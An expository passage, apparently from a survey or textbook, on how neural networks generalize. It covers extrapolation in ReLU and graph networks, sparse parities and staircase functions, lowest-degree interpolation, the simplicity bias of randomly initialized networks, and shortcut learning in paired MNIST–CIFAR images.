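Since ReLU networks extrapolate linear functions, an engineer can sometimes put the nonlinear part of a task elsewhere. Xu and colleagues studied this idea in graph neural networks, which take as input a set of nodes joined by edges. At each round, such a network applies the same small ReLU network to every neighbour of a node and combines the results, usually by adding them. One of their tasks was finding the length of the shortest path to each node. The classical Bellman–Ford algorithm solves it by repeating

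$$d_k(u) = \min_{v}\,\left[\,d_{k-1}(v) + \text{length}(v, u)\,\right],$$

where $d_k(u)$ is the shortest distance to node $u$ in at most $k$ steps and $v$ ranges over its neighbours. If the graph network combines its results by taking the minimum, the small network has to learn only an addition, which is linear. If it combines them by adding, the small network has to reproduce the effect of the minimum, which is not.

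The version with the minimum did much better on graphs with sizes, structures and edge lengths outside the training range. The version with the maximum likewise did much better when the task was to find the largest number of edges at any node. For that task, Xu and colleagues proved that the version with the maximum extrapolates in the lazy regime if the training graphs are varied enough. Training only on cycles, in which every node has two edges, does not meet this condition.

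Changing the inputs can have the same effect. To predict how objects move under gravity, a network has to compute a force that varies with the inverse square of distance. When Xu and colleagues supplied this force as an input for each pair of objects, the network extrapolated better to unseen masses and distances, even though the new input added no information. These changes mattered much less inside the training range, where an ordinary ReLU network can approximate the nonlinear step. Good test results within that range are therefore weak evidence that a network will extrapolate.

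Another option is to change the units. Networks with tanh units extrapolated a tanh target if the training range was wide enough, and networks with one hidden layer of squaring units extrapolated a quadratic. Networks with more layers of squaring units, which can produce higher powers of the input, failed to extrapolate the quadratic. All these fixes require the engineer to know or search for the right nonlinearity. Xu and colleagues suggest that pretraining on a broad range of unlabelled data could supply the nonlinearity instead, by learning features in which the task is closer to linear, but they did not test this.

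## Parities and staircases: low-degree functions first

Gaps in the training data, such as photographs that show camels only in deserts, are easiest to study exactly when every input is a string of bits. If we write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, the product of several bits is $-1$ exactly when an odd number of them are $-1$. Such a product is a parity. Every function of $d$ bits is a sum of parities with numerical coefficients, and each function has only one such sum. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

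$$\tfrac12\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3).$$

The degree of a function is the number of bits in its longest product, so this one has degree 3. Degree resembles frequency because flipping any one bit in a product of many bits changes the product's sign.

The two rules in the first section's three-bit table differ in degree. If we write 0 as $+1$ and 1 as $-1$, Rule A is $x_1$ and Rule B is $x_1x_2x_3$. They agree on the four labelled strings because $x_2 = x_3$ in all of them, so $x_2x_3 = 1$. A preference for low degree would select Rule A.

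### Finding the hidden bits

In the sparse parity problem, the label is the product of $k$ bits chosen in secret from $d$. With 4 hidden bits among 51, there are 249,900 possible choices. Each example rules out about half of the remaining choices, so a few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the right one.

Parities can be hard to learn because a nearly correct guess predicts the labels no better than a bad one. If the label is $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ and the guess is $x_1x_2x_3x_5$, their product is $x_4x_5$, which averages to zero over random inputs, so the guess is right half the time. A method that learns only from noisy averages of this kind, such as gradient descent with noisy gradients, needs on the order of $d^k$ of them. If the labels contain no errors, linear algebra solves the problem quickly, but it uses individual examples rather than averages.

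A gradient still carries a faint signal. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, worked it out for one ReLU unit with all weights equal to 1 and a loss equal to minus the label $y$ times the output. The gradient for weight $i$ is

$$g_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\;\mathbf{1}(x_1 + \dots + x_d > 0)\,\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. If bit $i$ is hidden, $y\,x_i$ is the product of the other $k-1$ hidden bits, because $x_i^2 = 1$. If it is not, $y\,x_i$ is a product of $k+1$ bits. Both products are only weakly correlated with whether most bits are $+1$, but the shorter one is correlated more strongly. The gradient is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ for a hidden bit and $d^{-(k+1)/2}$ for any other. For $d = 51$ the exact sizes are as follows.

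| Hidden bits $k$ | Gradient, hidden bit | Gradient, other bit | Examples at which sampling noise falls to the hidden-bit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | 93 million |

For a fixed $k$, the number in the last column grows like $d^{k-1}$. Barak and colleagues used this calculation to prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns any parity with an even number of hidden bits. The proof requires starting weights of $\pm1$ and batches of at least about $d^k$ examples, which are large enough for a single step to reveal the hidden bits.

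### Flat curves and hidden progress

Real training uses much smaller batches. Barak and colleagues trained networks to compute the parity of 2, 3 or 4 unknown bits among 10, 20 or 30, using fresh examples at every step and batches of 1 to 1,024. Their 15 main designs included ReLU networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units, and single units whose response rises and falls like a wave. In every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers also succeeded but needed larger batches and the Adam optimizer.

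The number of training steps grew roughly like $d$ to a power proportional to $k$, although nothing in the networks favoured functions of few bits. The power was higher for larger $d$. The small networks could not have been in the lazy regime, because a fixed kernel needs on the order of $d^k$ features to fit every parity of $k$ out of $d$ bits.

In most runs, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. One of the architectures, which multiplies $k$ weighted sums of separate groups of bits, shows why. Suppose there are 300 bits in three groups of 100, with one hidden bit in each group and all weights starting at 1. The average gradient is zero for every weight except the three on the hidden bits. Each of those grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, so $dw/dt = w^2$ and $w = 1/(1-t)$. But the 99 other bits in a group add up to about $\pm10$ on a typical input,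 so the hidden bit rarely determines the sign of the sum until its weight is close to 10.

| Time $t$ | Weight of each hidden bit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 48.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0% |

The weights grow throughout training, but the error drops noticeably only near the end. Barak and colleagues proved that for three or more hidden bits, the share of training time spent above 49% error approaches 100% as the groups get larger. They also found that in ordinary networks, progress was visible in the largest change in any weight since the start while the loss was still flat. However, in networks with 1,000 units that raise their input to the $k$-th power, the error fell steadily from the beginning.

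Two results suggest that the pattern did not come from random search, which makes no progress until it happens on the answer. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but none of a million runs did. Widening a network should also speed up a random search by giving it more guesses at once, yet training time levelled off even with 3 million units. How long a run took depended more on the starting weights than on the random examples.

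The loss can be hard to descend even if it has no bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that a model built as a tree of small multiplications has no bad minima of smallest norm when the target is the parity of all $d$ bits. From a half-learned state, there is always a path along which the loss falls, but any such path has order at least $d/2$. This makes it extremely flat at first, so learning the rest may still be difficult.

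### Staircases

Adding simpler terms to a parity can make it much easier to learn. Compare

$$f(x) = x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3.$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ both have degree 3 and depend on the same three bits, but $g$ is a staircase, in which each term adds one bit to the previous term. For a hidden unit with weights $w$ and activation $\sigma$, the gradient on $w_i$ is proportional to the average of $y\,x_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)$. When $y = g$, the term $x_1$ gives $w_1$ a strong gradient from the start, because $x_1 \cdot x_1 = 1$. Once $w_1$ has grown, $\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ depends on $x_1$, so it is correlated with $x_1x_2 \cdot x_2 = x_1$, and $w_2$ gets a strong gradient. The third term then does the same for $w_3$. When $y = f$, the gradient on $w_1$ depends on the correlation between $x_2x_3$ and $\sigma'(w\cdot x)$, which is weak until both $w_2$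 and $w_3$ have grown.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measured this difference by what they call the leap. If $S_1, \dots, S_m$ are the sets of bits in the function's terms, then

$$\text{Leap} = \min_{\text{orderings}}\;\max_i\;\big|\,S_i \setminus (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{i-1})\,\big|.$$

The leap is the largest number of new bits that any term adds, with the terms ordered to make that number as small as possible. The only term in $f$ adds three bits, so the leap of $f$ is 3. The leap is 1 for $g$ and 2 for $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$.

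They conjectured that SGD needs about $d^{\max(\text{Leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, which would be of order $d^2$ for $f$ and $d$ for $g$. Each step computes a gradient with $d$ components for every unit, so total computing time would be of order $d^3$ for $f$ and $d^2$ for $g$. The bias therefore depends on more than degree, since $g$ would take as little computing time as a function of degree 1. Lazy training cannot benefit from the staircase, because the number of examples any kernel method needs depends only on the degree and is of order $d^3$ for both functions.

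The conjecture covers fully connected networks whose starting weights have no preferred direction, trained with the squared loss on a fresh example at each step. The inputs must be independent balanced bits or Gaussian numbers, and the target must depend on a fixed number of them. Targets with certain special coefficients are exceptions. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) had already shown that a leap of 1 is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for very wide networks with one hidden layer to learn in a number of steps proportional to $d$.

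For larger leaps, Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture only for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, using networks with smooth units and a modified SGD that trains one layer at a time. Their proof that training moves from plateau to plateau requires the leaps to increase. In an experiment with ordinary SGD on 100-bit inputs, the target had terms with 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each including all the bits of the one before. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each new one.

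Training usually reuses examples, which the conjecture does not cover. Abbe and colleagues suggested that reuse could reduce the number of examples needed to about $d^{\max(\text{Leap}/2,\,1)}$, or $d^{1.5}$ for $f$, but did not prove it. When Barak and colleagues reused a small training set, with weight decay, the network first memorized it and only much later learned the parity. This delayed generalization is called grokking. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes a modified gradient step for the hidden layer, meant to shorten the delay, and tests it on sparse parities with up to 400 bits.

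### When some inputs never occur

Suppose the true function is $x_1x_2$, but $x_1 = 1$ in every training example. The functions $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ then fit equally well, and so does any mixture $(1-\alpha)x_2 + \alpha x_1x_2$. If training produces $x_2$, the prediction has the wrong sign on every input with $x_1 = -1$, and more training data with $x_1 = 1$ cannot correct this.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, found that several kinds of network learn $x_2$, or something close to it. They call this solution the lowest-degree interpolator. Among all perfect fits, it has the smallest sum of squared coefficients on the highest-degree products, with ties broken by the same sum at each lower degree in turn. This fit is always unique.

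The lowest-degree fit can be quite unlike the true function. If the target is the majority of three bits and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are never both $-1$ in training, it is

$$\tfrac12\,(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3).$$

This function is correct on all six training inputs. On the two missing inputs, where the majority is $-1$, it predicts $1$ if $x_3 = 1$ and $-3$ if $x_3 = -1$.

Abbe and colleagues proved that this bias holds for random features models, in which only the output weights change during training, as their number of units and then the number of bits go to infinity. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest output weights. Each random unit responds to a product of $k$ bits with a squared strength of about $d^{-k}$, so a coefficient $c$ on that product adds about $c^2d^k$ to the squared norm of the output weights. For the mixture above, the total is about

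$$(1-\alpha)^2\,d + \alpha^2 d^2.$$

If we ignore constant factors, its minimum is at $\alpha = 1/(1+d)$, which is about 6% for 15 bits and 1% for 100. The same trade-off between cost and fit favoured the slow wave in the eight-sample example.

They also studied linear networks with a constant term, where an input bit that is always 1 could play the same role as the constant. They proved that when training starts from a small initialization, the constant in the last layer grows first and the frozen bit gets almost no weight.

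In experiments on 15 bits, transformers that process the whole input at once learned functions very close to the lowest-degree fit. For example, when the target was $x_1x_2$ and no training example had both bits equal to $-1$, they learned $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. The lowest-degree fit would be correct if the true function were simple, so the result shows a preference for low degree rather than a general failure to extrapolate. The fit is wrong when the target has high degree and the training data lacks the inputs that would reveal this.

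### Longer inputs

Missing inputs also explain some failures on problems longer than those in the training data. For parity, $+1$ bits have no effect on the answer, so the number of $-1$ bits acts as the length. Suppose the target is $x_1x_2x_3$ and no training input has more than one $-1$. The degree-1 function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2$ then fits the training data perfectly. It predicts $-3$ for an input with two $-1$s, where the answer is 1, and $-5$ for three, where the answer is $-1$. It extrapolates linearly, as a ReLU network does outside its training range.

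In general, if training inputs contain at most $r$ values of $-1$, some function of degree at most $r$ fits them. Abbe and colleagues proved that for a parity of $k$ bits, the lowest-degree fit has a squared error above $\binom{k-1}{r}^2$, which is 4 in this example. When they trained a fully connected network on the parity of 15 bits, it put more weight on low-degree terms and less on the full product as the training inputs got shorter. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that a lowest-degree fit to short inputs does not depend on the later bits, so it cannot be correct on longer inputs if the true function depends on those bits.

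### Where the preference weakens

The bias toward low degree depends on the activation function. ReLU random features respond to products of 3, 5 or 7 bits about as weakly as to products of one more bit. Abbe and colleagues tested this with the target $x_0x_1x_2 + x_0x_3x_4x_5$ and $x_0$ fixed at 1 in the training data, so the lowest-degree fit is $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4x_5$. The ReLU model dropped $x_0$ from the first term but split the second equally between $x_3x_4x_5$ and $x_0x_3x_4x_5$. A random features model with a polynomial activation found the lowest-degree fit.

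Networks that learn features can also keep part of the higher-degree term. This happened in a fully connected network with four hidden layers and in a network with one hidden layer scaled to stay in the rich regime. Large learning rates increased the effect.

The number of irrelevant bits matters too. When the target was the parity of four bits, one of them frozen, with no other bits in the input, a transformer almost recovered the true function. With a few irrelevant bits added, it learned the lowest-degree fit again. This is consistent with the formula for $\alpha$, in which a higher-degree term has a relatively larger penalty when $d$ is large, although the formula was derived for a different model.

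The bias also weakened in transformers whose only information about position came from a causal mask, which lets each position use only earlier ones. When the target was a product of two of 16 bits and one of those two was frozen, these networks gave the higher-degree term 55% and 47% of the weight in two of eight placements, but at most 15% in the other six. Adding explicit position information reduced the largest share to 17%.

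An engineer who knows something about the target can also counteract the preference for low-degree functions. In one experiment, the target was a sum of 15 products, each of three neighbouring bits on a circle, and one combination of three bits was missing from training. Adding a penalty for outputs that changed when the bits were shuffled cut the transformer's squared error on the missing inputs from 8.14 to 0.95.

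### Easier inputs and better-ordered lessons

The cost of a parity depends on the inputs being balanced. Suppose each bit is $+1$ three times out of four, so that its average is $\tfrac12$, and write $x_i = \tfrac12 + z_i$. Then

$$x_1x_2x_3 = \tfrac18 + \tfrac14(z_1 + z_2 + z_3) + \tfrac12(z_1z_2 + z_1z_3 + z_2z_3) + z_1z_2z_3.$$

The parity is now a staircase in the centred bits $z_i$, and each hidden bit is correlated with the label on its own. Several earlier papers had proved that networks learn parities efficiently from unbalanced inputs, so Barak and colleagues used balanced ones.

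Abbe and colleagues used the same idea to design a curriculum that starts with inputs containing few $-1$s and adds others in stages. In the three-bit example, the network first learns $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2$, which is wrong on inputs with more $-1$s but identifies the hidden bits. Later stages have to add only a few bits at a time. A fully connected network learned the parity of 30 bits this way, while the same network without the curriculum failed even with 100,000 examples. Inputs with few $-1$s are rare in a random sample, so they expect the method to work better when the learner can request them.

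Revealing part of the answer simplifies the problem in a similar way. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) points out that a learner that knows one bit of a three-bit parity only has to learn a two-bit parity, which takes a number of examples roughly proportional to the input length.

More units can also make up for less precise gradients. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves that a network with on the order of $d^{k-1}$ hidden units can identify any parity of $k$ bits from a single gradient, even if each component has a constant-sized error. A single unit can do the same only if the gradient is precise enough to separate the hidden bits from the rest. For the ReLU unit in the first table of this section, with 4 hidden bits among 51, that means detecting a difference of about 0.001.

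## Random weights on seven bits: are most networks simple functions?

The preference for low degree in the last section came from the training gradients, but some preference for simple functions may exist before training begins. The parameter-function map sends each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and some functions come from far more settings than others. If we draw the weights at random, $P(f)$ is the probability that the network computes the function $f$.

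These probabilities can be uneven even for a single unit that reads one bit $x$, equal to 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when $wx + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise. The unit can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the bit and flip the bit. Its output depends on the sign of $b$ when $x = 0$ and on the sign of $w + b$ when $x = 1$. If $w$ and $b$ are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, these signs agree with probability 3/4, because both quantities contain $b$. Each constant function therefore has probability 3/8, while copying and flipping have probability 1/8 each.

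### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this for a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, one output bit and 2,001 weights, counting additive constants. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so a function is a list of 128 output bits, and there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The network can express almost all of them.

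They drew the weights $10^{10}$ times from one distribution and $10^7$ times from each of several others, and counted how often each function came up. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would be about $10^{-19}$. Instead, some functions came up again and again, and the choice of distribution made little difference. The function of rank $r$ had a probability close to

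$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r}.$$

This is a form of Zipf's law, and Valle Pérez and colleagues adjusted no constant to make it fit. It implies the following probabilities.

| Rank | Probability of that function | Share of all draws up to that rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 3.3% |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-8}$ | 16% |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-10}$ | 21% |
| $2^{64}$ | $6 \times 10^{-22}$ | 51% |

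Ten billion draws can test the law only down to about rank $10^8$, so the estimate that probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude is an extrapolation. Nearly four fifths of the draws give functions too rare to measure individually. But if the law holds throughout, half of all random networks compute one of the $2^{64}$ most probable functions, which make up one part in $2^{64}$ of the total.

### Why complex functions cannot be common

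The Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the function's 128 output bits. A program could contain a description of the network and how we draw its weights, compute the probability of every function, and give likelier functions shorter code words. A function with probability 1/1,024 would get a code word of about 10 bits, so its $K(f)$ is at most about 10 bits plus the fixed length of the program. A function with a large $K(f)$ therefore cannot be likely.

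Dingle, Camargo and Louis turned this kind of argument into a practical bound in 2018:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}.$$

No program can compute $K$ in general, so $\tilde K$ is a computable approximation. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network and the approximation but not on $f$. The bound assumes that the map is nonlinear and has a short description, and that there are many functions and many more weight settings than functions. It also assumes that the map does not mostly produce outputs like the digits of $\pi$, which have a short description but a high $\tilde K$. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this last condition the least understood.

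The length of a network's description grows much more slowly with the number of inputs $n$ than the $2^n$ bits needed to describe a typical function of $n$ bits. At seven inputs the margin is small, because $2^n$ is only 128 bits, or sixteen characters of text. The main evidence for the bound here is therefore how well it fits the measured frequencies.

The bound doesn't make any function likely. A model with 128 parameters, each setting the output on one input, satisfies the bound while giving every function probability $2^{-128}$. The bound allows parity to be common because parity has a short program, but a network may still need unusual weights to compute it. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that the bound describes the form any bias will take but doesn't prove that one exists. Further results show that functions drawn at random will usually lie close to the bound on a logarithmic scale.

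### Four functions, five measures

Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a file compression method. They wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs, with the inputs in numerical order from 0000000 to 1111111. The method cuts the string from left to right into words, each the shortest piece that has not occurred before (an earlier occurrence may overlap the new piece). The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times $\log_2 128 = 7$. Constant functions score 7 by definition.

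Copying the first bit gives 64 zeros and then 64 ones. This string splits into three words (a single zero, 63 zeros followed by a one, and the remaining 63 ones), so its score is $3 \times 7 = 21$. The parity string starts 0110100110010110 and splits into 13 words, beginning with 0, 1, 10, 100, 1100 and 1011, so its score is $13 \times 7 = 91$.

| Function of seven bits | Lempel-Ziv | Sensitivity | Critical sample ratio | Entropy | Degree |
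|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first bit | 21 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 only on 1111111 | 17.5 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 7 |
| Parity of all seven | 91 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Sensitivity is the share of single-bit changes that alter the output, and the critical sample ratio is the share of inputs for which at least one such change alters it. Entropy measures how evenly the outputs split between 0 and 1. The constant function is the simplest by every measure, but the measures rank other functions differently. By degree, the function that detects 1111111 is as complex as parity, while the first four measures place it close to the constant function. The critical sample ratio is the same for copying a bit as for parity, because under both functions every input has a neighbour with the opposite output.

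Lempel-Ziv complexity also depends on the order of the inputs. Copying the fourth bit scores 28, although it is the same task as copying the first with the bits relabelled. If the list began with all the inputs that have an even number of ones, parity would become 64 zeros followed by 64 ones and score 21. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect this dependence to be negligible when the ordering is simple.

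In their samples of $10^8$ draws, every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Probability also fell as several other complexity measures rose, including sensitivity, the critical sample ratio and the length of the shortest logical expression found for the function. They left out functions that came up only once, since such a function may be far rarer than one in $10^8$.

All these measures describe functions, but the local learning coefficient describes a setting of the weights. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* discusses it as a measure of network complexity. Around a minimum of the loss, let $V(c)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $c$ of the minimum. As $c$ shrinks, $V(c)$ shrinks like $c^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. A small $\lambda$ means that many nearby settings work almost as well.

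Two parameter settings that compute the same function can have different coefficients $\lambda$. For example, the model $ab^2$ with target 0 has squared loss proportional to $a^2b^4$. At $(a, b) = (0, 1)$ the loss stays below $c$ while $a$ is within about $\sqrt{c}$ of zero, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$. At $(1, 0)$ it stays below $c$ while $b$ is within about $c^{1/4}$ of zero, so $\lambda = \tfrac14$.

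### From likely functions to good predictions

A bias in random networks matters for learning if training tends to find functions with a high $P(f)$. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-bit network on some of the inputs and found that the error on the rest rose with the target function's complexity. On completely random targets, the network did no better than a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the training data perfectly. Ordinary SGD often failed to fit the training data, so they used a variant that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong.

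For larger problems they relied on a theorem from a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes. Suppose training picks each perfect fit with a probability proportional to $P(f)$. Then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of $m$ training examples, the expected error $\epsilon$ on new data satisfies

$$-\ln(1 - \epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m - 1},$$

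where $P(U)$ is the probability that a random network fits all the training examples. They estimated $P(U)$ from the known behaviour of infinitely wide networks. With 10,000 images sorted into two classes, a convolutional network had an error of 2.3% on MNIST, against a bound of 13.4%. On CIFAR-10 the error was 32.0% and the bound 48.5%. The MNIST bound corresponds to a $P(U)$ of roughly $10^{-620}$. The average for all possible labellings of 10,000 images is $10^{-3010}$, so the true labels are vastly more likely than typical ones. When Valle Pérez and colleagues randomized some of the labels, $P(U)$ fell by many orders of magnitude and the bound rose along with the real error.

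### Is it only a preference for constant outputs?

In the single-unit example, the bias is entirely toward constant outputs. Other studies have found that networks on bits are biased toward functions with low entropy, which give nearly the same answer everywhere. This bias would help little on a task with equally many examples of each class.

To test whether the bias is only toward constant outputs, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a smaller seven-bit network on targets with exactly 64 ones, which gives the highest possible entropy. The error on new inputs still varied considerably and still rose with Lempel-Ziv complexity, and on some simple targets the network did better than a random choice among functions that fit the training data perfectly. So the bias is not merely toward constant outputs, but the test does not show how much of the spread in $P(f)$ comes from entropy alone.

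The preference for constants also depends on how we encode the inputs. If the single unit's input is $-1$ or $+1$ instead of 0 or 1, its two outputs depend on the signs of $b - w$ and $b + w$. These signs are independent, so all four functions have probability 1/4 and the preference disappears.

### A weaker bias in the chaotic regime

One way to test whether the bias causes good generalization is to weaken it and see whether performance drops. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, did this with seven-bit inputs and a network of 10 layers of 40 tanh units, varying the spread $\sigma_w$ of the random weights from 1 to 8. Deep tanh networks become chaotic when $\sigma_w$ is large, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The bias toward simple functions weakened as $\sigma_w$ grew. With ReLU units, $\sigma_w$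 made hardly any difference.

At $\sigma_w = 8$ the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but this bias was too weak to make most networks simple. The number of functions of complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. If each has a probability of about $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any complexity. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution like this at $\sigma_w = 1$. If the probability falls only as $2^{-0.8K}$, the total for functions of complexity $K$ grows like $2^{0.2K}$, so it is about a million times larger at $K = 120$ than at $K = 20$. At $\sigma_w = 8$, nearly all random networks were complex. At $\sigma_w = 1$, most networks are therefore not simple, but simple functions are far more common among them than among functions in general.

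They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks classified every training example correctly. There are $2^{64}$ functions that fit those examples. On simple targets, the network with $\sigma_w = 8$ made many more errors on the other 64 inputs than the network with $\sigma_w = 1$. It usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the network with $\sigma_w = 1$ usually learned simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets.

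Larger starting weights can also change how training proceeds, for example by making it lazier, so this comparison alone does not isolate the bias in random networks. Mingard and colleagues provided better evidence with a prediction they made without training any networks. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples with probability $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%. For each complexity, they averaged the probability of fitting the examples over the five most accurate functions, then multiplied it by the chance that a random network computes a function of that complexity. The result matched the main trends in what trained networks learned, for both values of $\sigma_w$ and several targets.

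They also discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity, which turns a preference for simple functions into a restriction. Once the limit was high enough to include the target, raising it further steadily increased the error of a learner that picks at random among functions that fit the training data perfectly. It hardly affected the network with $\sigma_w = 1$, so a strong enough preference for simple functions makes the restriction unnecessary.

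On 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, fully connected tanh networks also generalized worse as $\sigma_w$ or the depth increased. These problems are too large for the full calculation, so the explanation for them relies on their similarity to the seven-bit case.

### Other units, other biases

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared many architectures with random weights. Most of their networks had two inputs, so they could evaluate each on a grid and view the result as a grayscale picture. They measured each picture's average frequency, the average order of the polynomials needed to build it, and its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The three measures agreed closely.

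With ReLU units, virtually every random network was simple, whatever its depth or weight size, but with tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with both. The ReLU result seems stronger than the flat distribution that Mingard and colleagues found, but the setting and the scale of complexity are different.

| Lowers complexity | Makes no difference | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
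| ReLU and similar units | Width | Other units, such as tanh and sine |
| Small weights | Size of the additive constants | Large weights |
| Layer normalization | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal signals together |

Teney and colleagues also built a network whose weights directly set the strengths of sine waves, without favouring any frequency. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new data. They conclude that simplicity bias comes from particular designs, and that engineers may have settled on those designs because they suit real data.

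To test whether the bias survives training, the researchers used lists of integers from 0 to 15, with labels that depended on the remainder when the sum is divided by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the faster the label changes as the sum grows. ReLU networks could fit the training data for all three versions but worked on new examples only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units solved all three once the researchers tuned a constant that multiplies the input to each unit, and the best constant was larger for the faster-changing labels. Other units failed at every setting, so matching the overall complexity of the target is not enough.

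The same approach works, with less precision, on transformers. Teney and colleagues generated 100-token sequences from untrained copies of GPT-2. The sequences were fairly repetitive by default, more repetitive with ReLU units, and less repetitive with tanh or sine units.

A simplicity measure that works on small networks may fail on large ones. Several measures track how much the output changes as the input changes, but multiplying a straight line by ten makes its output change ten times as much without making it less simple. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) raise this problem for CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. They instead compared sensitivity to coarse and to fine image detail. In one CLIP model, smoothing the ReLU units raised the ratio of the two from 1.59 to 2.42, while the older measure stayed at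 0.31 or 0.32. A stronger bias by their measure was associated with better results on images from unfamiliar conditions, but with less resistance to adversarial attacks, which alter images slightly to cause errors.

### Random networks and trained ones

None of this guarantees that a trained network resembles a random one. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the spread of the weights after SGD was ten times smaller than they had assumed for random networks. With the smaller spread, their bounds on the error rose above 50%, the error expected from guessing. They suggest that SGD may favour good solutions more strongly than random sampling does. Pakman and colleagues found such an advantage, though it generally shrank with more training data. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalize at all, and expect feature learning during training to explain much of the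 remaining performance.

Researchers also disagree about what a random network can tell us. *How You Start Matters for Generalization* traces good generalization to the network's output before training, but Teney and colleagues argue that the architecture causes both the initial output and the generalization. When they initialized a network that has a strong simplicity bias with weights that compute a complex function, training did not end at a complex solution. In the lazy regime, though, the starting function can decide the result, as in the example with eight samples of a wave. So the outcome probably depends on both the architecture and how far training moves the weights.

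## Images with an easy and a hard feature: when simplicity misleads

A preference for simple functions helps only if the simple pattern in the training data also holds elsewhere. Otherwise it is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions that matter later. For example, a network that sorts birds into land and water species may learn to rely on the background, and then misclassify a duck on a lawn. It is hard to tell which features a network uses in ordinary photographs, so Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images whose features they could separate in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

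### Shuffling one half at a time

Each image has an MNIST digit in one half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the other. One class always pairs a zero with a car and the other always pairs a one with a truck, so either half is enough to tell the classes apart. A GoogLeNet trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

After training networks on 50,000 such images, Shah and colleagues replaced the digit in each test image with one from a random test image. The digit then carried no information about the label, but the photograph still did. In a separate test, they shuffled the photographs and left the digits unchanged. They measured performance by AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve. The AUC is 1 if every truck image gets a higher score than every car image, and about 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to the label.

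| Network | AUC, images unchanged | AUC, photographs shuffled | AUC, digits shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The networks relied entirely on the digits. Shuffling the photographs barely changed even the distribution of the networks' output scores. Two other pairings of digits and photographs gave the same result.

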